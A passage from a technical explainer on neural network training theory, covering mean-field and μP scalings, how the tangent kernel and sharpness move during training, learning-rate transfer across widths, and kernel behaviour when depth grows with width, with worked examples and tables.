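where $\mu$ is the distribution of the units' weights. As the width goes to infinity, $\mu$ becomes a smooth cloud of units, and gradient descent moves the cloud according to a differential equation. The units move by an amount that does not shrink with width, so the kernel moves too.

Only the older theory fits naturally with a fixed Hessian, because in the newer one the curvature changes during training even at infinite width. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* is by someone who knew the newer theory but had missed the older one, and who suspects that the shared name was the reason.

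### Changing the scale of the output

The $uv$ network shows what the new scaling does. Let

$$f=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m u_iv_i,$$

with the same start as before: every $u_i$ is 1, half of the $v_i$ are 1 and the other half are $-1$. The kernel is now $(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/m^2$, which shrinks like $1/m$, so at a constant learning rate a wide network would hardly train. Multiplying the learning rate by $m$ fixes this. The output then moves at a rate set by the effective kernel, $m\Theta=(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/m$.

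Making the weights smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$ gives the same training without the large learning rate. The kernel is then $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$, as *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) notes.

Under gradient flow the weights obey

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-r\,v_i,\qquad\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-r\,u_i,$$

with no width in either equation. Each unit depends on the others only through the error $r$, which in turn depends only on the average of $u_iv_i$. This is where the name comes from, since mean-field methods in physics replace many separate interactions with one average.

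As before, training multiplies every sum $u_i+v_i$ by $e^s$ and every difference $u_i-v_i$ by $e^{-s}$. The output is $\sinh 2s$ and the effective kernel is $2\cosh 2s$, so

$$m\Theta=2\sqrt{1+f^2}.$$

With a target of 3, the effective kernel rises from 2 to 6.32 at every width. Units that start at $(1,1)$ end at $(2.48,2.48)$, and units that start at $(1,-1)$ end at $(0.40,-0.40)$.

The model Hessian is smaller than under the usual scaling, with eigenvalues of $\pm1/m$ instead of $\pm1/\sqrt m$. But the parameters now move about $1.6\sqrt m$, so the gradient of the output changes by $1.6/\sqrt m$. The gradient starts with a length of only $1.4/\sqrt m$, so the kernel changes despite the smaller Hessian.

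### The loss Hessian under this scaling

The learning rate includes a factor of $m$, so the relevant curvature is $m$ times the loss Hessian. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) calls the largest eigenvalue of this rescaled matrix the effective sharpness.

In 2019, Jacot and colleagues calculated how the new scaling affects the two parts of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ contains a product of two first derivatives of the output, so dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ divides $G$ by $m$. The residual term $R$ contains a single second derivative, so the same change divides $R$ only by $\sqrt m$. Multiplying both terms by $m$ then restores $G$ to its original size and leaves $R$ larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$.

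The $k$-th moment of $R$ therefore grows by a factor of $m^{k/2}$. Its second moment was finite under the old scaling but is now proportional to the width, which makes it far larger than the second moment of $G$. Jacot and colleagues suggest that a dominant $R$ may be characteristic of networks whose kernel moves. Their calculation applies only at initialisation, and their formulas for the limiting moments depend on a conjecture that their earlier theorem still holds when all the layers widen together.

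The $uv$ network follows this scaling. At the start, the error is $-3$, $G$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 2, and $R$ has $m$ eigenvalues of 3 and $m$ of $-3$. At width $m = 10{,}000$, the squared eigenvalues sum to 180,000 for $R$ and 4 for $G$.

The sum of squares overstates how much $R$ matters for the learning rate, because it adds up 20,000 directions that are each only moderately curved. In the kernel regime, the Hessian's eigenvalues are just those of $G$ together with those of $R$. That no longer holds here, because the effective sharpness is 4.16 rather than 2 or 3. In this example the effective sharpness at output $f$ is $\sqrt{1+f^2}+\sqrt{1+(2f-3)^2}$.

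| Output | Effective kernel | Effective sharpness, any width | $2/\text{sharpness}$ | Sharpness with the usual scaling, width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.16 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 3.65 | 0.55 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 6.32 | 0.32 | 2.00 |

The sharpness first falls, because $R$ shrinks with the error, and then rises as the kernel grows. Since $u_i^2+v_i^2$ is never less than $2u_iv_i$, every solution with an output of 3 has an effective kernel of at least 6. No solution is therefore stable above a base learning rate (the rate before multiplying by $m$) of 0.33, however wide the network is. The sharpness measured before training would suggest that any base learning rate below 0.48 is safe.

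### Which scalings let the kernel move

The factor in front of the sum could also be something between $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/m$. Suppose it is $m^{-a}$, with a learning rate proportional to $m^{2a-1}$ so that the effective kernel still starts at 2. The same calculation gives

$$\text{effective kernel}=2\sqrt{1+\frac{f^2}{m^{2-2a}}}.$$

For any $a$ below 1, the fraction vanishes as the width grows and the kernel is constant in the limit, although it may take a very wide network to get there. With $a=3/4$ and a target of 3, the kernel rises by 4.4% at width 10,000, compared with 0.04% for $a=1/2$. For $a$ above 1, the kernel grows without limit as soon as the output leaves zero, and gradient descent with steps of finite size blows up. Only $a=1$ gives a kernel that moves and stays finite. (Golikov had found the in-between scalings in 2020 and showed that their limits differ from both of the well-known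 ones.)

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. They let the factor in front of each layer, the variance of its initial weights and the learning rate all scale as powers of the width. Some choices are unstable, meaning that values inside the network or its outputs blow up. Others are trivial, meaning that the network's function never changes. Every remaining choice has one of two kinds of limit:

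- In a kernel limit, the outputs follow gradient descent with a constant kernel.
- In a feature-learning limit, the values in the last hidden layer change during training.

No choice gives both. The theorem covers a fixed number of training steps, so it is compatible with the catapult effect, which needs a number of steps that grows like $\log m$. The theorem also keeps depth fixed, and Li points out in *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit* that the kernel can also move if depth grows in proportion to width.

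Putting $1/m$ in front of every layer is not enough to extend the mean-field scaling to deep networks. A sum of $m$ random terms has size about $\sqrt m$, so dividing it by $m$ shrinks the signal by a factor of $\sqrt m$, or a hundredfold per layer at width 10,000. Golikov found that with more than two hidden layers, ordinary gradient descent has no useful limit under this scaling.

In the notation used here, Yang and Hu's solution, μP, keeps the usual $1/\sqrt m$ scaling between hidden layers, uses $1/m$ only at the output, and makes the learning rate proportional to $m$.

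| Scaling | Factor between hidden layers | Factor at the output | Learning rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | Constant | Kernel |
| Standard | None (weights have variance $1/m$) | None (weights have variance $1/m$) | At most proportional to $1/m$ | Kernel |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | – | $1/m$ | Proportional to $m$ | Feature learning |
| μP | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ | Proportional to $m$ | Feature learning |

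"Maximal" in the name refers to how much each layer's weight changes contribute to the next layer. If training changes the weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the input to each unit in the next layer changes by the corresponding entry of $\frac1{\sqrt m}\Delta W h$, where $h$ is the vector of activations in the previous layer. μP makes this change as large as possible without letting it grow with width.

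Under the NTK scaling, each hidden weight changes by about $1/m$. If $m$ such changes all push a unit's input the same way, their sum divided by $\sqrt m$ changes that input by about $1/\sqrt m$. Under μP, each weight changes $\sqrt m$ times as much, so the input changes by about 1. If the constants of proportionality are 1, a hidden weight at width 10,000 changes by 0.0001 under the NTK scaling and by 0.01 under μP. Both changes are small, but the input to a unit changes by 0.01 under the NTK scaling and by 1 under μP, which can change the features substantially.

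Yang and Hu also proved that if a network has a feature-learning limit, its output before training must tend to zero for every input as the width $m$ goes to infinity. This follows from the factor of $1/m$, which reduces a random sum of size $\sqrt m$ to size $1/\sqrt m$.

Yang and Hu tested μP on Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. With feature learning, the two groups separated, and more clearly in wider networks. Infinitely wide networks with feature learning also performed better than both the kernel limit and finite-width networks, though the finite networks came closer to the infinite-width performance as their width grew.

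### Calculating a kernel that moves

In the $uv$ network, one equation for a typical unit is enough to track the kernel. Deep networks are harder to analyze because a random matrix connects each hidden layer to the next, and gradients pass back through the same matrix during training. The updates therefore depend on the initial weights, so one can no longer treat those weights as fresh random numbers.

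Dynamical mean-field theory, which comes from the physics of disordered materials, deals with this dependence. Bordelon and Pehlevan applied it to the training of deep networks in 2022. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, use a version in which a single random process represents all the units of a layer. For layers of equal width whose weights start with variance 1, the contribution of the initial weights to a unit's input at step $t$ is

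$$\chi(t)=u(t)+\sum_{s<t}R_\phi(t,s)\,g(s),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}[u(t),u(s)]=C(t,s)=\langle\phi(t)\phi(s)\rangle.$$

Here $\phi(t)$ is the value of a typical unit in the previous layer, and the angle brackets denote an average over units. The first term is Gaussian noise, as in an untrained network. The second term is the lasting effect of earlier updates. In it, $g(s)$ is the gradient signal at step $s$, and the response $R_\phi(t,s)$ measures how strongly that signal still affects $\phi(t)$.

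The process and the averages $C$ and $R_\phi$ depend on each other. One can solve for both by guessing the averages, simulating many typical units, recalculating the averages and repeating until they stop changing. The kernel at each training step is a sum over layers, in which each term multiplies the average similarity of the values entering a layer by the average similarity of the gradients coming back to it. If both similarities stay at their initial values, the kernel is the constant $\Theta_\infty$.

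Lauditi and colleagues tested the theory on a tanh network with three hidden layers and ten input numbers. The theory correctly predicted how the similarities between hidden values changed during training, along with the largest eigenvalues of the hidden weights. The calculation quickly becomes demanding because $C$ has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of steps. With 100 examples and 1,000 steps, $C$ has ten billion entries per layer.

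The infinite-width equations also cannot show how networks of different widths differ. To study these differences, Lauditi and colleagues used deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of examples grow in proportion. The largest kernel eigenvalue grew in almost the same way at every width under μP, but its growth depended strongly on width under the NTK scaling.

Their theory is a limited guide to language models because it assumes that training adds a few large eigenvalues to the hidden weights and leaves the rest of the spectrum alone. This described image classifiers on CIFAR-10 well, but in small language models training reshaped the whole spectrum.

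### Sharpness under μP

Noci and colleagues partly explained why the effective sharpness of μP networks follows nearly the same path at every width. They studied a two-layer linear network of width $m$, with $d$ inputs and one training example for each. The network has $m(d+1)$ weights, but a closed set of equations for $1+d+d^2$ numbers completely describes its outputs and kernel. With ten inputs and width 1,000, the equations involve 111 numbers, compared with 11,000 weights.

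Under μP these equations do not contain the width, even for narrow networks, so networks of different widths differ only in their random starting values, by about $1/\sqrt m$. Noci and colleagues did not prove that the whole path of the sharpness is independent of width, since these starting values differ.

One experiment compared narrower μP convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one of width 4,096, which stood in for infinite width. The gap in the largest kernel eigenvalue grew roughly with the square of training time, while the gap in sharpness shrank towards zero.

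This is surprising because the kernel and the sharpness are closely linked for squared loss. One reason may be that these networks were trained with cross-entropy, where $G$ also contains the weights $\ell_i''$. These weights fall as the network becomes more confident and can offset a growing kernel. Noci and colleagues suggest another reason. During training, the sharpness tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ (the edge of stability) and then stay near that value. Networks with the same base learning rate would therefore end up with the same sharpness even if they differed in other ways. Agreement while the sharpness is still rising is thus better evidence of similar curvature than agreement afterwards.

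The agreement has exceptions. Smaller Hessian eigenvalues settled at lower values in narrower networks, so a small network is a less reliable guide to the full spectrum, which noisy quadratic models and the effective dimension depend on. Late in training with cross-entropy, the sharpness began to fall at different times for different widths, and the best learning rate then shifted slightly.

### Why learning rates transfer

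Tuning a large network takes a lot of compute, so people would like to tune the learning rate on a small one and reuse it. The same rate must then work at both widths, but the curvature can change during training as long as it changes in the same way in both networks. In the $uv$ example under the new scaling, the limit of 0.33 on the base learning rate applies at widths 100 and 10,000. Tuning the narrower network doesn't require measuring the Hessian, because the trial runs already go through the sharpest part of training.

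Under the NTK scaling, the largest stable learning rate at the end of the same example is 0.55 at width 4, 0.96 at width 100 and 1.00 at width 10,000. These values also approach a limit, so a learning rate from a wide enough network would work for wider ones, but one from the width-4 network would be too small by almost half.

Learning rates can also transfer across widths when the curvature is constant. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a linear network that starts with μP weights but trains only one matrix, which makes it a linear model with a fixed Hessian. Its best learning rate at width $m$ differs from the infinite-width value by only about $1/\sqrt m$.

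Tuning a small model under μP can save a lot of compute. *σTransfer* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on a language model with 40 million parameters and reused them for one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% of the compute needed to train the large model once.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof for deep networks, though only for linear ones in which the first and last layers stay fixed. For any fixed number of steps, the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as the width grows. After one step, with $k$ trained matrices and the loss averaged over $n$ examples, the constant is

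$$\eta_\infty=\frac nk\cdot\frac{y^\top Ay}{\|Ay\|^2},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{d}.$$

With two trained matrices and the earlier pair of inputs (60° apart, with targets 3 and 1), this gives 0.70. Under the standard parameterisation, if the learning rate is not corrected for width, its best value goes to zero as width grows.

Convergence could still be too slow for transfer to help at realistic widths. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) compare the gap between the best loss at width $m$ and its infinite-width value with the extra loss a large network suffers from using the small network's learning rate. Near the optimum, this extra loss is proportional to the square of the learning-rate error. If both the loss gap and the learning-rate error are $1/\sqrt m$, then at width 10,000 the loss gap is 0.01 and the extra loss is about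 0.0001, so there is little reason to tune again.

μP does not guarantee this. In one of their synthetic tasks, the best learning rate for a two-layer ReLU network shifted abruptly at width 8,192. They also argue that the connection between the largest Hessian eigenvalues and the best learning rate remains unclear, since a stable learning rate is not necessarily the best one. They propose a different explanation, which is that most of the fall in the loss comes from a few directions in each layer that behave the same at every width. The other directions improve the loss in wider networks but hardly affect the best learning rate. They found this pattern in language models trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser.

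Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026), in *Measuring the Local Shape of Learning-Rate Transfer Curves*, connect the two more directly. They assume that a trained network has the lowest loss possible with a sharpness $\lambda_{\max}$ of exactly $2/\eta$, and derive how the final loss depends on the learning rate:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\eta}=-\frac{2\,\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2}{\eta^2\,\nabla\mathcal L\cdot\nabla\lambda_{\max}}.$$

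The formula matched the slopes measured in networks at the edge of stability. When networks of different widths all reached this state, the best learning rate did not shift with width, which agrees with Noci and colleagues. The formula's denominator contains the gradient of the sharpness, which is zero if the Hessian is fixed, so no quadratic model of the loss could produce this result.

Researchers dispute how much of the success in practice is due to μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) describes the argument for transfer as "a heuristic without guarantees" and notes that the standard parameterisation with a separate learning-rate scaling for each layer can work equally well or better. The standard parameterisation remains the most common choice, according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026). Its infinite-width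 limit has a constant kernel, but real networks that use it learn features, probably because they have finite width and train with larger steps than the limit allows. Noci and colleagues found that the sharpness of such networks changed during training in clearly different ways at different widths, so the curvature of a small network is a less reliable guide to that of a large one.

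## Depth growing in proportion to width

Every limit so far has kept depth fixed while width grows, so the depth-to-width ratio $L/m$ falls to zero. If depth also grows, the outcome depends on how the two limits are taken. If width goes to infinity first, the kernel stays constant in training at every depth, but it distinguishes less between inputs as depth increases. If depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel stays random at initialisation and can change by a substantial fraction in the first training step. These results are for plain fully connected networks, and residual networks behave differently.

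### Width first, then depth

In the earlier recursion for the ReLU kernel, an input of length $\sqrt d$ has $\Theta(x,x)=L$, because every layer adds 1. For two different inputs, every layer shrinks the angle $\varphi$ between them. Once the angle is small, each layer raises $1/\varphi$ by about $1/(3\pi)$, so after $\ell$ layers $\varphi\approx3\pi/\ell$. The next layer then adds nearly 1 to $\Theta(x,x')$ and removes a fraction $\varphi/\pi\approx3/\ell$ of the previous value. If $\Theta(x,x')$ grows like $a\ell$, then $a=1-3a$, so $a=\tfrac14$.

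The starting angle does not appear in this answer. The table gives $\Theta(x,x')/\Theta(x,x)$ for two pairs of inputs.

| Depth $L$ | Inputs 60° apart | Inputs 90° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.379 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 0.278 | 0.273 |
| 1,000 | 0.254 | 0.253 |

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, in *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime*, proved that the ratio converges to 1/4 for ReLU networks and 1/3 for tanh networks, with an error of order $(\log L)/L$. The proof assumes that the initial weights keep signals the same size from layer to layer.

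For a very deep ReLU network, the kernel matrix is therefore close to $L$ on the diagonal and $L/4$ off the diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue is about $L(n+3)/4$ and all the others are about $3L/4$. With 1,000 examples and 100 layers, these are about 25,000 and 75. The largest stable learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/L$, but it stays constant during training, so the fixed-Hessian assumption holds.

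The trained network is nearly useless, though. It fits its training examples, but any new input has the same kernel value, $L/4$, with all of them. Kernel regression then predicts

$$f_\infty(x)=\frac{1}{n+3}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i$$

for every new input, assuming zero initial outputs. In the earlier example with targets 3 and 1, the network with three layers of weights predicted 2.06 for an input halfway between the two. An infinitely deep one predicts 0.8 there and at every other new input.

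Hayou and colleagues compared this kernel regime with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy for fully connected networks.

| Depth | ReLU, kernel regime | ReLU, ordinary training | Tanh, kernel regime | Tanh, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.1% | 55.1% | 48.3% | 56.1% |
| 30 | 48.3% | 56.1% | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| 300 | Failed | 30.3% | Failed | 58.3% |

The kernel did no worse at depth 30 than at depth 3, so the loss of information matters only after many layers. At depth 300 the ordinary tanh network still trained well, which a constant kernel cannot explain.

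### A defence of the kernel at large depth

The result above holds the set of inputs fixed as depth goes to infinity. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that predictions can stay stable and informative if depth and training time instead grow with the size of the dataset. With more data, a new input is more likely to lie close to a training example, and it takes more layers to erase the difference between close and distant inputs.

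The recursion supports this. For two inputs 1° apart, $1/\varphi$ starts at 57 and grows by $1/(3\pi)$ per layer, so it takes about 540 layers to double. At depth 100 their kernel ratio is still about 0.79, compared with 0.27 for inputs at right angles, so the kernel can still distinguish near neighbours from distant inputs. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that predictions continue to depend on the input if depth grows no faster than about the inverse of the smallest angle between training inputs.

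Close neighbours also give the kernel matrix very small eigenvalues. Fitting the data exactly requires dividing by these eigenvalues, which can make predictions very large. Stopping training at time $t$ replaces the factor $1/\lambda$ with $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, which never exceeds $t$. St-Arnaud and colleagues therefore also choose a stopping time that depends on the dataset.

The depth this allows depends on the data. In one example, about a billion inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere in 128 dimensions. With a probability of at least 96%, no two are closer than about 41°, so there are hardly any near neighbours and the useful depth is small. Real images are less evenly spread, so the useful depth should be larger for them.

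The paper also disputes the description of the kernel regime as "lazy". In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 10,000, training on text moved the last hidden layer's vector of unit values by a distance of 4.9, although no unit changed by more than about 0.1. This movement is compatible with a constant kernel. If typical unit values are of order one, the vector's length is about 100, so it moved by about 5% of its length.

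None of this covers networks whose depth is comparable to their width. St-Arnaud and colleagues assume width grows much faster than depth and note that most networks in practice have a small depth-to-width ratio.

### Random factors in a linear network

When depth and width grow together, the randomness of individual layers no longer averages out. A network without nonlinearities is enough to show this, and Li uses it to introduce the proportional limit. Each layer computes $h^{(\ell+1)}=\frac1{\sqrt m}Wh^{(\ell)}$, where $W$ has independent standard Gaussian entries. For a given $h^{(\ell)}$, the entries of $Wh^{(\ell)}$ are independent Gaussians with variance $\|h^{(\ell)}\|^2$, so

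$$\|h^{(\ell+1)}\|^2=\|h^{(\ell)}\|^2\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g_i^2,$$

with independent standard Gaussian $g_i$. The layer multiplies the squared signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $2/m$. The mean square of this factor is $1+2/m$, and the factors of different layers are independent, so after $L$ layers

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[\|h\|^4\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|h\|^2\big]^2}=\Big(1+\frac2m\Big)^L\approx e^{2L/m}.$$

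This is the same expression as in the earlier fourth-moment example. For width 100:

| Depth $L$ | $(1+2/m)^L$ | $e^{2L/m}$ | Standard deviation relative to the mean | Median relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 47% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 7.39 | 250% | 0.37 |

The median falls below the mean because the factors multiply. The logarithm of the squared signal is a sum of $L$ small random terms, each with mean about $-1/m$ and variance about $2/m$. The logarithm is therefore close to Gaussian, with mean $-L/m$ and variance $2L/m$. In a typical network of depth and width 100, the squared signal shrinks to about 0.37 of its starting value, and a few networks with very large signals keep the average at 1.

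### The kernel of a deep ReLU network

The kernel value $\Theta(x,x)$ is a sum over layers, and each layer's term is the squared signal entering that layer times the squared gradient returning to it. The signal has passed through all the earlier layers and the gradient through all the later ones, so each term contains about one random factor per layer of the network.

For a ReLU layer, the factor is $\frac2m\sum_i\max(0,g_i)^2$. The mean of $\max(0,g)^2$ is $\frac12$ and the mean of its square is $\frac32$, so the variance of the factor is

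$$\frac4m\Big(\frac32-\frac14\Big)=\frac5m.$$

This is larger than $2/m$ because the number of active units also varies. By the same argument as before, the second moment of one term in the kernel is about $e^{5L/m}$ times its squared mean.

Hanin and Nica proved this scaling for the whole kernel. Their networks start with weights of variance $2/m$ and zero biases, and the average kernel value is $L(\tfrac12+\|x\|^2/d)$. Their first theorem is

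$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2}\asymp e^{5L/m},$$

where $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors. Their second theorem concerns the change $\Delta\Theta$ after one gradient step with squared loss on the single example $x$. Per unit of learning rate, the average relative change has size

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Delta\Theta(x,x)]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]}\asymp\frac{L^2}{m\,d}\,e^{5L/m}.$$

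If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/m_\ell$ over the layers replaces $L/m$. One layer of width 10 therefore adds as much randomness as 100 layers of width 1,000.

Because of the unknown constants, the first theorem cannot tell whether the kernel is nearly deterministic at a small ratio such as $L/m=0.1$. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, calculated the limit exactly. For a fixed input dimension and $\lambda=L/m$, it is

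$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2}\to\frac{e^{5\lambda}}{2\lambda}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\lambda}}{4\lambda}\Big).$$

| $L/m$ | $e^{5L/m}$ | Exact limit | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 240% |
| 1 | 148 | 56 | 740% |

The exact values are lower than the exponential because the kernel adds up terms from different layers. Terms from layers that are far apart share fewer random factors, so some of the randomness averages out. In experiments with 500 initialisations per network, at widths of 100, 200 and 500, the measured ratios were close to the formula's values.

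The kernel's relative variance, or dispersion, is the exact limit minus 1. Even at $L/m=0.1$ it is 0.45, so the infinite-width recursion gives a poor estimate of any particular network's curvature. Measuring that network's own kernel avoids the problem. The fixed-Hessian assumption fails only if the kernel changes during training, so dispersion alone doesn't rule it out.

### What the first step shows

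Hanin and Nica's second theorem suggests that the kernel does move, but the size of the effect depends on two conventions. The factor $1/d$ applies to inputs of length about 1. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, as in the earlier examples, their more general formula gives $L^2/m$ instead of $L^2/(md)$. The learning rate also matters, because the average kernel grows in proportion to $L$ and a stable learning rate must therefore shrink like $1/L$. With both adjustments, the relative change in one step is of order

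$$\frac Lm\,e^{5L/m}.$$

Up to a constant, the change is 0.17 when the depth-to-width ratio $L/m$ is 0.1, 6 when it is 0.5 and 148 when it is 1. For a network with five layers of width 1,000, the change is about 0.005. If this ratio stays fixed, the change does not vanish as the network grows.

These are averages over initialisations, and rare networks with very large kernels contribute a lot to them. Even a learning rate of $1/L$ may be far too large for those networks, so a typical network could change much less than the average suggests.

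The theorem also covers only one step on one example. Later steps could reverse the first change or add to it. Hanin and Nica say it is unclear whether the same scaling holds for larger batches or for kernel values between different inputs. The theorem does not show that the change helps the network learn features, since a kernel can change without becoming better suited to the task.

Hanin and Nica also note that training is numerically unstable unless $L/m$ is fairly small. They conjecture that in some range of small but nonzero $L/m$, networks are stable enough to train and their kernels can still adapt to the data.

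### Ordered, critical and chaotic initialisation

All of this assumes a ReLU network whose weights have variance $2/m$. If the variance is $\sigma_w^2/m$ instead, each layer multiplies the squared length of the gradient passing back through it by $\chi=\sigma_w^2/2$ on average. Over 50 layers, $\chi=0.9$ shrinks the squared length to 0.5% of its original value, and $\chi=1.1$ enlarges it about 117 times. Researchers call the initialisation ordered if $\chi<1$, chaotic if $\chi>1$, and critical, or at the edge of chaos, if $\chi=1$.

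The names come from networks with nonlinearities such as tanh. In the ordered phase, different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and in the chaotic phase, similar inputs drift apart. (In a ReLU network without biases the angle between inputs shrinks in all three phases, and only the size of the signals differs.)

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) calculates how the kernel of a tanh-like network depends on depth when width goes to infinity first. The predictions in the table are for targets that average to zero.

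| Phase | Largest kernel eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue relative to the others | Predictions on new inputs | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Approaches a constant | Grows exponentially | Still depend on the data | Roughly constant |
| Critical | Grows like $L$ | Approaches $(n+2)/2$ | Fade like $1/L$ | Shrinks like $1/L$ |
| Chaotic | Grows like $\chi^L$ | Approaches 1 | Fade exponentially | Shrinks like $\chi^{-L}$ |

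Deep chaotic networks are easy to train but do not generalise. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Those far into the chaotic phase reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which is chance level. *Order and Chaos* (2019) describes this contrast through the normalised kernel, which approaches the same value for every pair of inputs in the ordered phase and zero for every pair of different inputs in the chaotic phase.

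Hayou and colleagues conclude that both phases give trivial performance at large depth, whereas Xiao and colleagues find that ordered networks can still generalise. Training time explains most of this disagreement. In the ordered phase the kernel values become almost identical, but kernel regression divides by the small differences between them, which restores the information. Gradient descent needs exponentially more steps to do the same as depth increases, by a factor of about $e$ for every 9.5 layers when $\chi=0.9$. In Hayou and colleagues' experiments, the kernel regime with ordered initialisation already failed at depth 30.

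Seleznova and Kutyniok worked out what happens in each phase when depth and width grow in proportion, for ReLU networks with zero initial biases.

| Phase | Kernel dispersion at initialisation | Average relative change in the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
| Critical | Grows exponentially with $L/m$ | Of the order found by Hanin and Nica |
| Chaotic | Grows exponentially with $L/m$ | Goes to infinity |

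The theorem proves the infinite change in the chaotic phase for a constant learning rate. The kernel grows exponentially with depth in this phase, so a constant learning rate soon becomes unstable. The theorem does not cover a learning rate that shrinks fast enough to compensate.

In the ordered phase the kernel is predictable because only the last few layers contribute to it. The gradients for a layer's biases shrink by a factor of $\chi$ for each later layer, so the biases contribute about $1+\chi+\chi^2+\dots=1/(1-\chi)$ to the kernel. With $\sigma_w^2=1$ this is 2, and the last five layers supply 97% of it. The weights contribute almost nothing because the signal from the input has nearly disappeared. Even with hundreds of layers, the network's kernel therefore behaves like that of a shallow network that receives very little signal from its input.

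The limit also requires a large enough width, because the corrections to it are of order $1/((1-\chi)m)$. At width 200, a network with $\chi=0.99$ therefore still behaves much like a critical one.

Seleznova and Kutyniok had already measured the kernel over whole training runs in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020). The norm of the kernel matrix changed little in the ordered phase at any depth, but it changed substantially in the chaotic phase, and more so in deeper networks. The phase with the most stable kernel was also the hardest to train, because ordered networks became untrainable at much smaller depths than the others.

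The kernel's entries can change relative to one another even when its norm is stable. In the 2022 paper, Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of width 300 on MNIST using Adam, with $\sigma_w^2$ set to 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2. During training, kernel values between digits of the same class became larger than those between different classes. The kernel changed noticeably even in the ordered network. The guarantee for the first step of gradient descent therefore does not extend to a long run with a different optimiser.

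### Expanding in the depth-to-width ratio

If $L/m$ is small but not zero, the infinite-width theory can be corrected rather than discarded. Roberts and Yaida (2021) do this in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Hanin, by expanding the distribution of trained networks in powers of $1/m$. They find that each further term is smaller by a factor of about $L/m$.

At infinite width, only the output and its first derivatives matter. The first correction also requires the second and third derivatives. The second derivatives determine how the kernel starts to move, and the third derivatives determine how that movement changes. The kernel in the corrected theory therefore depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

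For small $L/m$, the exact limit of the ReLU dispersion in the earlier table is about $1+\tfrac{11}{3}L/m$. This first-order approximation is close at $L/m=0.1$, where it gives 1.37 and the exact value is 1.45, but far too low at $L/m=1$, where it gives 4.7 and the exact value is 56.

Roberts and Yaida distinguish three cases:

- As $L/m$ goes to zero, the infinite-width description is accurate, but the network is not really deep.
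- If $L/m$ is small and positive, the first correction describes the trained network well.
- If $L/m$ is much larger than 1, networks differ so much between initialisations that no simple description works.

They estimate an optimal ratio between the last two cases. Residual connections can raise this ratio. Their calculations follow the methods of theoretical physics and are not rigorous proofs. They chose not to print the experiments they used to check the formulas, so the book offers little evidence of how accurate the expansion is for real networks.

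The expansion explains why depth and width enter as a ratio, but only for the usual scaling of the output. Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, extended it to a family of scalings with a parameter $s$ between 0 and 1. The factor at the output is $m^{-(1+s)/2}$ and the learning rate is proportional to $m^s$, apart from any dependence on depth. This gives the NTK scaling at $s=0$ and μP at $s=1$. The leading change in the kernel during training is then proportional to

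$$\gamma=\frac{L}{m^{1-s}}.$$

For fixed depth, this agrees with the earlier $uv$ calculation, where the change in the kernel depended on $f^2/m^{2-2a}$ when the output was multiplied by $m^{-a}$. Depth multiplies that change by $L$.

| Scaling | Growth of depth | Dispersion at initialisation | Kernel during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0\le s<1$ | Fixed | Vanishes | Constant |
| $s=0$ | Proportional to $m$ | Remains | Moves |
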